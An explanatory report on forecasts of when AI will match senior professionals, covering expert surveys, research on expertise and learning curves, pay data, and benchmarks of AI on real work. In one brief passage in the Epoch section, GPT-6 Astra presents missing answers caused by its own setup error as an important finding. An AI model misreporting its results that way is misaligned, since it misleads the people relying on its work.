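The biggest apparent gap comes from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The project surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. It asked some of them when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). It asked others when, for any *occupation*, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers ("full automation of labor"). The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

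Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, machines that do every occupation should be possible too. The 69 years between the two dates therefore can't be the time AI would need to learn whole jobs after mastering every task, although they look like it.

Slow adoption doesn't explain the difference either. AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" when it asked about tasks, and its question about occupations was also about what machines could do. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment.

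The remaining difference is a framing effect, in which two ways of asking nearly the same thing draw very different answers. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves. The effect has also lasted. The 2022 survey gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, and the 2016 survey put them 45 and 120 years away. One plausible explanation is that "every task" brings to mind separate, well-defined pieces of work, while "every occupation" brings to mind a surgeon handling an unexpected bleed and a frightened family. If so, people asked about tasks may have forgotten some of the hardest ones. People asked about occupations may equally have underrated machines because they couldn't picture one in the role. We can't tell from the survey which group was closer to the truth.

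The very late dates also depend on how analysts process the survey answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance in 10 years, 10% in 20 and 30% in 50. That person gave no year for a 50% chance, so the year assigned to it depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

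The surveys give dates for some individual jobs. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the 2016 round, the median estimates were that AI would surpass humans at translation by 2024, truck driving by 2027 and surgery by 2053. Of these three, only surgery is among this report's eight example jobs, and its date is also an arrival date. It is about eight years before that round's date for all tasks and about 83 years before its date for all jobs.

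### One researcher's own job

*How close is AI to taking my job?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in February 2026, used a more direct method. Its author chose three pieces of work that people at Epoch had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one, and estimated when AI would succeed on its first try, counting two rounds of staff comments as part of that try.

| Task | What AI managed in February 2026 | His forecast |
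|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of an economic model with over 40 parameters | A working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% by end of 2026, 50% by late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | A readable draft with so many small errors that he would rather start again | 5% by end of 2026, 50% by late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article into two publishing systems | The main text copied into one system, with made-up footnotes | 10% by end of 2026, 50% by mid-2028 |

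He finds the writing easier than the programming, but he expects AI to take longer to learn it. The last task is two hours of tedious copying and formatting. One AI agent attempted it by scrolling through the document and reading it screenshot by screenshot.

These dates estimate when AI will be able to do particular tasks, and the author doesn't expect to lose his job when it can do the third. As AI takes over some of his work, other parts will become the bottleneck. If AI wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, for example, the scarce skill would be asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He thinks AI might do large chunks of his present work between 2027 and 2029, and that his job would last "a handful more years" after that. Those extra years resemble a competence gap, but they start when AI can do many of his tasks, not when it becomes superintelligent. Superintelligent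 AI might close the gap much faster.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. AI's success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They forecast that if the trend lasts, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030.

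That forecast is for "minimally sufficient quality", well below what an employer expects from someone with ten years in the job. An AI with a high success rate can also be an unreliable employee. If it succeeds at 95% of tasks and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 in a row without a failure only 36% of the time.

### How far to trust the forecasters

Most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of ability. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

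The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI Impacts ran a newer round with over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, and Todd reports that their median date was about 2054. Todd adds that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and that it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September. The institute's panel came closer but still expected slower progress than this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

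The panel made a similar mistake in the survey that produced the 2050 date. Its median forecasts for the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. METR published a result of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Forecasters who are this far behind on measurable skills may well be too late on professional competence, so I think 2050 is more likely to be too late than too early.

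The AI Futures Project has done better on speed, but its dates move a lot. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts Kokotajlo's median for AGI at around 2070 in 2018, 2029 in 2021 and 2027 in December 2022. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted, an estimate they later revised to 75%. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. Less than three months later they brought them forward sharply, after METR estimated a speed-up that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance.

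Predictions about jobs have tended to err in the opposite direction, expecting change too soon. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks prominent public predictions and had settled five by September 2026. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

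We would expect AI to improve quickly on tests and enter jobs slowly if the competence gap were long, but also if AI could already do the jobs and only the diffusion gap were long, so we can't tell from the record which is the case. The forecasts of intervals can't be scored yet either, because the intervals begin when superintelligent AI arrives, and it hasn't.

### Why so few forecasts go job by job

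Software engineering has a trend that forecasters can extend. The Epoch AI author could compare his programming task with METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete. For writing, he found no clear trend and resorted to what he calls "vibes-based forecasting". Forecasters would have even less evidence for jury selection or for managing a fund through a crash.

Money also affects the order. The same author counts about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States, with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs at about $70,000. Total pay is very roughly $226 billion a year for software engineering and $25 billion for writing, so AI companies have about nine times as much financial reason to work on software first. To put a date on a smaller profession, a forecaster has to guess when an AI company will take an interest in it.

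It also takes an insider to know what a job involves. The Epoch AI author says he can't tell people in other fields much about when AI will do their jobs, because occupations vary so much. He adds that people often discover a job's bottlenecks only by running into them. He suggests that many people in exposed fields repeat his exercise on their own work. If a radiologist, a tax accountant and a trial lawyer each picked three real tasks and tested AI on them every year, forecasters would have a separate trend for each job, which they now lack.

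## Studies of how human professionals become senior

Employers usually measure seniority in years, which are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. To estimate how long an AI would take to match a senior professional, we need to know how professionals change during those years and which experiences cause the changes.

### What a senior has that a beginner lacks

*The training crisis* (Roberts and Wilkins, 2026) describes how lawyers develop judgment at law firms. A first-year associate spends weeks reading thousands of documents for a deal and learns what a normal clause looks like, how parties negotiate and where to look for risks. A decade later, clients trust her opinion on decisions that could determine whether the company succeeds or fails. But Roberts and Wilkins doubt that this is an efficient way to learn, and point out that nobody has shown that exhausted associates reading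 documents at 3 a.m. learn to spot privileged material well.

The psychologist Gary Klein found that experts mostly recognise a situation and know at once what to do, as Sotala (2016) explains in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*. The revised version of the paper retells one of Klein's cases, in which a fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was hotter than he expected, and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and then the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He couldn't say why he had given the order and at first put it down to extrasensory perception.

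A superintelligent AI might have inferred that the fire was in the basement, since a hot, quiet room and a fire that doesn't respond to water suggest that the source is somewhere else. But to notice anything odd, it would have needed to know how hot and loud an ordinary kitchen fire is. Klein's novices reason carefully and still do badly because they don't know which details matter.

### Repetitions predict performance better than years do

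*The Relationship Between Work Experience and Job Performance* (Quinones, Ford and Teachout, 2001) combined 44 correlations from earlier studies, with a total sample of 25,911. The jobs ranged from garment worker and mechanic to manager. A correlation of 0 means that experience and performance are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. The average was 0.27 after corrections for sampling error and unreliable performance measures. Experience therefore statistically accounts for about 7% of the differences in performance, which is the square of the correlation.

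The result depends a lot on what researchers count as experience:

| Measure of experience | Correlation with performance | Share of differences accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Number of times a person has done the work | 0.43 | 18% |
| Time spent | 0.27 | 7% |
| Experience of a particular task | 0.41 | 17% |
| Experience of a job | 0.27 | 7% |
| Experience of an organisation | 0.16 | 3% |

This supports a short competence gap, because many copies of an AI can accumulate repetitions much faster than a person can accumulate years. However, only five of the 44 correlations were based on counts of repetitions. One of the studies behind them compared the number of starters and generators Army mechanics had repaired with their scores on a hands-on test. That may be weak evidence about chief executives, who rarely make the same decision twice.

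Experience also predicted objective measures, such as sales or work samples, better than it predicted ratings (0.39 versus 0.24). Quinones and colleagues suggest that supervisors may judge newcomers leniently, giving a poor newcomer the same rating as an average veteran. Ratings would then understate how much people learn from experience.

Work experience gained before joining an organisation barely predicts job performance there. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, found a correlation of 0.06 across 44 samples and 11,785 people. Even for experience of relevant tasks, jobs or occupations, the correlation was only 0.07. Either correlation accounts for less than 1% of the differences in performance between workers.

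Skills may transfer poorly between workplaces, as Hugh-Jones suspects. Newcomers may also catch up quickly. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that earlier experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started a job, though few studies examined this. Hiring may distort the figure too, because firms that hire inexperienced people have often seen other strengths in them. If quick catching up is the main explanation, many employers ask for ten years' experience when much less would do, and an AI would have less to learn.

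We would see a weak correlation if everybody mastered the job in six months, and also if nobody ever improved, so we can't use it to decide which explanation is right.

### Kind and wicked environments

Whether people improve with practice depends on the environment they practise in. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Klein, who studied skilled experts, together proposed two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must have stable links between the signs an expert can observe and what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those links through long practice and feedback that is, in words Sotala quotes, "both rapid and unequivocal".

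A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but better bets win more money over time. Kahneman and Klein considered medicine and firefighting fairly regular. They thought predicting individual share prices was close to hopeless, because a price would already reflect any public information that could predict it.

Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, distinguished kind learning environments, where accurate feedback teaches people the right lessons, from wicked ones, where feedback misleads them. In his best-known example, an early twentieth-century physician seemed able to predict which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease and making his own predictions come true.

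More cases would only have made this physician more confident, and a thousand copies of an AI working the same way would have learned the same false lesson a thousand times faster. Better reasoning would help, because a cleverer doctor might have wondered whether he was causing the illness and tested the idea by washing his hands. Trial lawyers have a milder version of the problem, because settled cases never get a verdict.

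In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau grouped occupations by whether researchers agreed that their experts performed well or badly. He listed accountants, test pilots and insurance analysts as performing well, and stock brokers, court judges and people who select staff as performing badly. He found that good performers tended to face similar tasks repeatedly and to get quick, objective feedback.

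In jobs on the bad list, such as forecasting share prices, an AI may have little to catch up on. Sotala describes a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs predicted world events more accurately than professional intelligence analysts with classified information. Most of the amateurs had no special knowledge of the countries involved. But a portfolio manager also has to keep frightened clients from selling everything, and an AI would still have to learn to do that.

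An environment too irregular for people to learn from may still be regular enough for an AI. Weather forecasting relied largely on guesswork until meteorologists developed better theory. In a job like that, an AI might overtake senior professionals without ever learning what they know.

### Surgery, counted in operations

Surgery is the only one of the eight jobs for which researchers have good counts of how many cases people need to become senior. Vickers and Cronin (2010), in *Data and programming code from the studies on the learning curve*, describe studies of 7,765 patients who had their prostates removed by open surgery at four US institutions. *Analysis of the Learning Curve of Surgeons without Previous Experience in Laparoscopy* gives the five-year cancer recurrence rates as 17.9% for patients of surgeons with 10 earlier cases and 10.7% for patients of surgeons with 250. The difference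 is about one recurrence for every 14 patients. Rates improved little after 250 cases.

The number of cases a surgeon needs to learn an operation depends on the outcome measured and the technique. *Feasibility of laparoscopic radical prostatectomy initiation by a surgeon* gives 200 to 250 cases for removing all the cancerous tissue, but 10 to 250 for operating time in robot-assisted surgery. *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology*, a systematic review, includes one keyhole surgeon who left cancer at the edge of the removed tissue in 29.1% of the first 55 patients, 21.8% of the next 55 and 5.5% of the 55 after that.

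Earlier experience can even get in the way. In one study from the same review, surgeons accustomed to open operations needed about 700 keyhole cases to bring complications down, compared with 250 for surgeons without much of that background. In another study, recurrence was 12.3 percentage points higher among patients of surgeons who had previously done the open operation. These surgeons may have differed in other ways, such as age. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a more experienced learner always has less left to learn.

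The recurrence figures also leave unclear what feedback surgeons learn from. A surgeon who does 50 of these operations a year reaches 250 after five years, just as the five-year results for her first patients come in, so she can't have improved mainly by learning from those results.

Vickers and Cronin report that surgeons with fellowship training, an extra period of specialist training, had lower cancer recurrence rates as they gained experience. Surgeons without it started at a similar level and did not improve. Yet both groups improved similarly at leaving no cancer at the edge of the removed tissue, which a laboratory can check within days. I suspect fellows learn from their teachers which details of the operation affect recurrence, so they can correct themselves without waiting five years to see whether the cancer returns. But surgeons who choose fellowships may simply be better learners.

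If teaching is the explanation, feedback delay may matter less for matching seniors than for surpassing them. An AI could compare its choices with those of excellent surgeons and correct the differences immediately. It would need to wait for patients' results only if it were trying to learn where those surgeons are wrong. Vickers and Cronin note that recurrence rates vary even among equally experienced surgeons, so the AI would have to be careful about whom it copied.

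### What employers pay for experience

Pay data give some evidence about jobs in which nobody counts cases. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses US earnings data from 2018 to June 2026 to examine how the value of another year of schooling or experience changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It compares the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the quarter least exposed.

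An extra year of schooling had raised pay by about 7.5% in the exposed occupations, but that return fell by 0.55 percentage points relative to the less exposed occupations. The return to another year of experience rose by 0.26 points for people three years into their careers, did not clearly change at 15 years, and fell by 0.12 points at 25 years.

To explain this, the economists treat a worker's output as a product of book knowledge, which AI can also supply, and practical knowledge, which it can't. In simplified form, the return to a year of experience is

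(share of output due to practical knowledge × proportional growth in that knowledge) − value lost on skills tied to older technology

When AI makes book knowledge easy to get, practical knowledge becomes relatively scarcer and its share rises, if the two complement each other. People early in their careers gain most because they learn fastest. Later in a career, the loss from outdated skills can outweigh the gain.

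Added together, the yearly changes on the economists' fitted line increased the pay advantage of someone with ten years' experience over a new entrant by about 2.3%. The increase was largest, about 2.8%, for people with 18 years' experience. Employers are therefore paying slightly more for seniority in the jobs where AI is most useful, which suggests that by mid-2026 AI had replaced more of what people learn at school than of what they learn at work. The increase shrinks after 18 years, which suggests that some of a veteran's experience concerns old methods that an AI could skip.

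Pay is an indirect measure of skill, though, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues count experience as years since leaving school, whatever people did in that time. The mix of workers has also changed. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites payroll data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. If firms now hire only the strongest juniors, the pay pattern could change even if people learn the same amount from a year of practice as before.

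*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) used AI to score about 19,000 job tasks on features including tacit knowledge. Occupations with higher tacit-knowledge scores tend to pay better. But the scores are AI estimates based on written task descriptions, which are a poor source of evidence about knowledge that people can't write down.

### Five years to senior, by assumption

Catrinescu models how a firm turns juniors into seniors. Skill runs from 0 to 1, a new entrant has 0.2 and a senior has at least 0.9. Unaided practice closes a fixed proportion of the remaining distance to 1 each year, so the time to become senior is

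t = (1 / κ) × ln[(1 − starting skill) / (1 − senior skill)]

where κ is the learning rate and ln is the natural logarithm. Catrinescu sets κ at 0.2, between two values from an earlier model. A new entrant then takes 5 × ln 8, or 10.4 years. The average junior, who already has a skill of about 0.73, takes 4.9.

These figures follow from the assumed threshold and learning rate, so they are not estimates of how long seniority takes. If a senior needed a skill of only 0.8, a new entrant would take 6.9 years to reach it, and at 0.95 it would take 13.9 years. Under the formula, progress also slows as skill rises, so going from 0.9 to 0.95 takes as long as going from 0.2 to 0.6. An AI with the same kind of learning curve could therefore do most of a job long before it did the job at senior level, though a learner with ten times the κ would reach senior level in about a year.

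Catrinescu also divides tacit work into a part common to many firms and a part specific to one, such as its clients, its old computer systems and the reasons for a decision it took in 2019. An AI company can learn the common part from all its customers, but the specific part only from that firm's senior staff as they use the AI. Catrinescu assumes the specific share is 40% and also tries 20% and 60%, because the share is "not measured anywhere we know of".

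In this model, AI never learns all of even the common part. Each year it learns 10% of what it doesn't yet know, and 3% of what it does know goes out of date, so its coverage settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.03), or 77%. These rates are also assumptions, and a superintelligent AI would presumably learn faster. At a learning rate of 100% a year, coverage would settle at 97%.

Senior professionals may lose skill while AI is catching up. Catrinescu describes a study of 19 Polish endoscopists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, they found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before their clinics adopted an AI detection system and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. If the effect is real, the competence gap could close partly because senior professionals become less skilled.

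### Sotala's argument from human experts to AI

In a 2017 paper, Sotala tries to infer from research on human experts how fast an AI could become one. He argues that both people and machine-learning systems become skilled by learning which features of a situation matter. Some people learn much faster than others from the same experience. Child prodigies reach a professional standard before adolescence and often have exceptional working memories. Energy and the size of the birth canal limit human brains, and Sotala sees no reason why the best possible learner should have the same limits.

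Learning still requires feedback, and critics say an AI would have to interact with the world for a long time to get it. Sotala replies that records can provide feedback. Chess players improve by covering up a grandmaster's next move, guessing it and then looking. An AI could do the same with millions of recorded conversations, predicting what each person will say next. He concludes that interaction needn't slow an AI down much, and that an AI might become a major actor in the world within "days or weeks". The revised manuscript's abstract omits that phrase.

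The chess method, like a fellowship, works well when feedback is slow, because the learner finds out immediately what an expert would have done without waiting for the outcome. A chess board shows everything the grandmaster could see, but the method works less well when the record omits what the expert was responding to, such as a phone call that changed a lawyer's mind. It also fails in wicked environments, where the AI would learn the expert's harmful practices, such as a doctor's habit that infects patients with typhoid.

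Sotala arrives at "days or weeks" by finding no lower limit on how long learning must take. That isn't evidence that learning would be quick, so the figure is not an estimate of the competence gap. He is also discussing an AI that can choose the easiest routes to power, such as mathematics and software security, while an AI that has to become an electrician can't switch to an easier subject.

### The eight jobs by four features

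Research on human experts suggests four features that could make a job slow for an AI to learn. The first two are the number of cases and the delay before the slowest important feedback arrives. The third is knowledge specific to one employer or client, which is harder to gather elsewhere. The fourth is rare events, such as market crashes, which every copy of an AI may meet at the same time, so that running more copies doesn't provide more examples.

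In the table, M marks figures from the prostate surgery studies, where five years is the follow-up period. Every other entry is a judgment. For the specific share, low means below about 20% of a senior's know-how, medium means 20–50% and high means more than half. The case numbers are rough guesses at how many cases a human sees before becoming senior. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need no more than that, and perhaps far fewer.

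| Job | Cases needed | Slowest important feedback | Share specific to one employer or client | Dependence on rare events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Thousands of code changes, dozens of larger projects | 1–3 years | High | Medium (major outages) |
| Tax accountant | 1,000 or more returns | 1–3 years, if an audit comes | Medium | Low |
| Radiologist | Tens of thousands of scans | Months | Low | Medium (rare diseases) |
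| Surgeon | About 250 for one operation (M), over 1,000 in all | 5 years for cancer recurrence (M) | Low | High (unusual anatomy, sudden bleeding) |
| Trial lawyer | Dozens of trials, hundreds of settled disputes | 1–3 years | Medium | Medium (surprises in court) |
| Portfolio manager | Thousands of trades, two or three market crises | 5–10 years | Medium | High (crashes) |
| Chief executive | Dozens of major decisions | 3–10 years | High | High (crises, takeovers) |
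| Electrician | 1,000 or more jobs | Years, for hidden faults | Medium (each building's wiring) | Low |

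## Tests of AI on experienced professionals' work, job by job

AI can now produce many reports, spreadsheets and legal documents that experts rate as highly as the work of professionals with 14 years' experience. But it still fails at most freelance projects when it has to do the whole project, including many that pay little more than $20 an hour. Estimates of how much AI has left to learn therefore depend heavily on which part of a job people test and what they count as a pass.

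### Documents as good as a professional's

OpenAI's GDPval, released in autumn 2025, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants, software developers and financial analysts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. The AI has to produce work such as a spreadsheet or a presentation. An expert in the field then compares it with a human professional's version without knowing which is which, and chooses a winner or calls a tie, according to Epoch AI.

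In the first results, covered in TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led, winning or tying against professionals 47.6% of the time. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports 70.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and OpenAI announced 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. A professional exactly as good as those the models were compared with would score a little over 50%, depending on the number of ties. On this kind of work, AI went from slightly behind experienced people to well ahead of them in about six months.

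However, Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do all of a profession's work. A lawyer's task comes with the relevant facts and a clear request, whereas a senior lawyer often has to find out which facts matter and sometimes has to talk the client out of the request. The percentage also doesn't show how bad AI's losing work is, because a dull presentation and a contract with a ruinous clause each count as one loss.

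### Whole projects for paying clients

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a building, animating an advertisement or programming a web application. The projects came from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They took people a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The AI passes a project if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

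The best AI passed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised this to 15.8% (38 of 240) by July 2026. One project was to redesign an engagement ring around a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone still looked amateurish. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no textures.

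The center also tried an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. To catch the fake picture, a judge has to view the 3D file in the right program, and today's AI is bad at using such programs. An AI that can't tell good work from bad also can't learn by grading its own practice.

These failures are poor evidence about seniority, though. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* values the projects at more than $140,000 for over 6,000 hours of work, or somewhere above $20 an hour. At that rate, few of them can require twenty years of experience. The AI mostly lacked visual judgment and skill with design software, which a much more capable AI might have before it had worked with any clients.

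The center found that AI did no worse on projects that took people longer. Some coding and digital art that would take a person hours takes AI minutes, but AI can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

### Law, medicine and finance

Mertens and colleagues covered far more occupations, collecting ratings of 41 AI models on about 12,000 examples of tasks. People with experience of the job rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 7 meant that the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better than an average worker's. Of the answers, 60% scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

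Those averages include small and old models, and none newer than the third quarter of 2025, so the best models of late 2026 should do considerably better. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect the best models to score 9 on 78–91% of tasks by 2030. But an AI only has to beat an average worker to score 9, so the scale doesn't measure whether it matches someone with ten years in the job.

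| Job | Group of occupations in the study | Answers usable without edits |
|---|---|---|
| Trial lawyer | Legal | 49.8% |
| Software engineer | Computer and mathematical | 55.6% |
| Tax accountant | Business and financial operations | 55.6% |
| Portfolio manager, chief executive | Management | 56.0% |
| Radiologist, surgeon | Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% |
| Electrician | Construction and extraction | 68.4% |

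Mertens and colleagues tested only work that involves text, so the electrician's score reflects tasks such as estimates and safety instructions, but not wiring. Trial lawyers do much more of their work in words, so the electrician's higher score doesn't show that AI is closest to replacing electricians. The legal score also comes from only 600 ratings, compared with almost 6,000 for business and finance.

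Models score lower on harder tests in law and finance. Mercor, an AI company, built APEX-Agents from the work of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. When Mercor released the test in January 2026, the best model completed 24% of the tasks on its first attempt, though several generations of models have appeared since. GDP.pdf, a test by the company Surge AI, requires models to combine evidence from tables, footnotes and exclusions in long professional documents. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra first on GDP.pdf, with a score of 33.2%.

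A GDP.pdf answer passes only if it meets every criterion the experts wrote. If a task had 12 criteria and a model had an independent 91% chance of meeting each one, it would pass only about a third of the time. A model with a low score may therefore be close to competent. The strict standard is still reasonable for a tax accountant, because one wrong figure can make the whole return wrong.

AI has beaten experienced doctors by a wide margin at some kinds of medical reasoning. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises in which the doctor or AI had to ask questions and order tests. Their best system got 85.5% of diagnoses right, while 21 doctors with a median of 12 years' experience averaged 20%. But the doctors were generalists who couldn't look anything up or ask a colleague. In a real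 clinic, they would have sent many of these patients to a specialist.

### AI research, where AI companies have every advantage

AI companies have more data on AI research than on any other profession, and more reason to automate it. If excellent reasoning were enough to make AI good at a job, we should see that in AI research first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In the same year, AI solved famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

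OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report subtitled *The jagged frontier*, covers much more ordinary work. OpenAI estimated how often AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps on a computer, finished what its researchers gave them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Work given to agents | Earlier success | Latest success |
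|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI acknowledges that part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. In OpenAI's earlier report from September, which has the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. The Center for AI Safety found that AI judges can be much too generous.

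The same company used its agents for both kinds of work, yet the success rates were 79% and 25%. To monitor a training run, an agent watches measurements for signs of trouble. Code that runs models for users has to be fast on particular chips and fit into a large existing system, and some mistakes appear only under heavy use. Experience with the system seems to matter for that work, but the tasks may also just be harder. We can't tell from the success rates which explains the difference.

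The agents also rarely decide what to work on. In September, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. In more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months, a human had to intervene at least once.

That advantage may not last long. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgment and credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, released a few months later. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of AI in ideas. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the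 abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

In February, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to automate three of his own tasks, and in October Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work.

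In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A careful junior researcher would probably have checked the settings first.

Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could already do it most of the time. Dropping it lowers the average, and if Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI masters, its score could stay low while AI takes over more of the work. Still, in a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newest models hadn't met the employee standard either.

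### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. A year later, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford published *CheXNet*, which seemed to support him. They trained a neural network on about 112,000 chest X-rays, then tested it on 420 images against four radiologists with between four and 28 years' experience. The network was slightly better at detecting pneumonia than the radiologists' average.

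But a radiologist checking an X-ray for pneumonia also has to notice a broken rib, a misplaced tube or a tumour that nobody asked about. In the Stanford comparison, neither the network nor the radiologists had a side view or the patient's history, which took away some of the radiologists' usual advantages.

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues reported in *PLOS Medicine* that a similar network, trained to detect pneumonia, often did worse on X-rays from hospitals it hadn't been trained on. Networks could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from almost perfectly. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, a network could do well in training partly by recognising the hospital, which wouldn't help it detect pneumonia elsewhere.

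Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. In May 2025, The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400, up 55% from 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In September, Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine Works in Progress that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

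These numbers would look much the same even if AI could do the job, so they don't prove that it can't. Hospitals would still need radiologists if insurers refused to cover scans that only an AI had read, and they might need more of them if AI made scans cheaper to read and doctors ordered more as a result. Of the three causes that Mousa thinks contributed, only AI's weak performance in real hospitals is a competence gap. The other two are legal barriers and growing demand.

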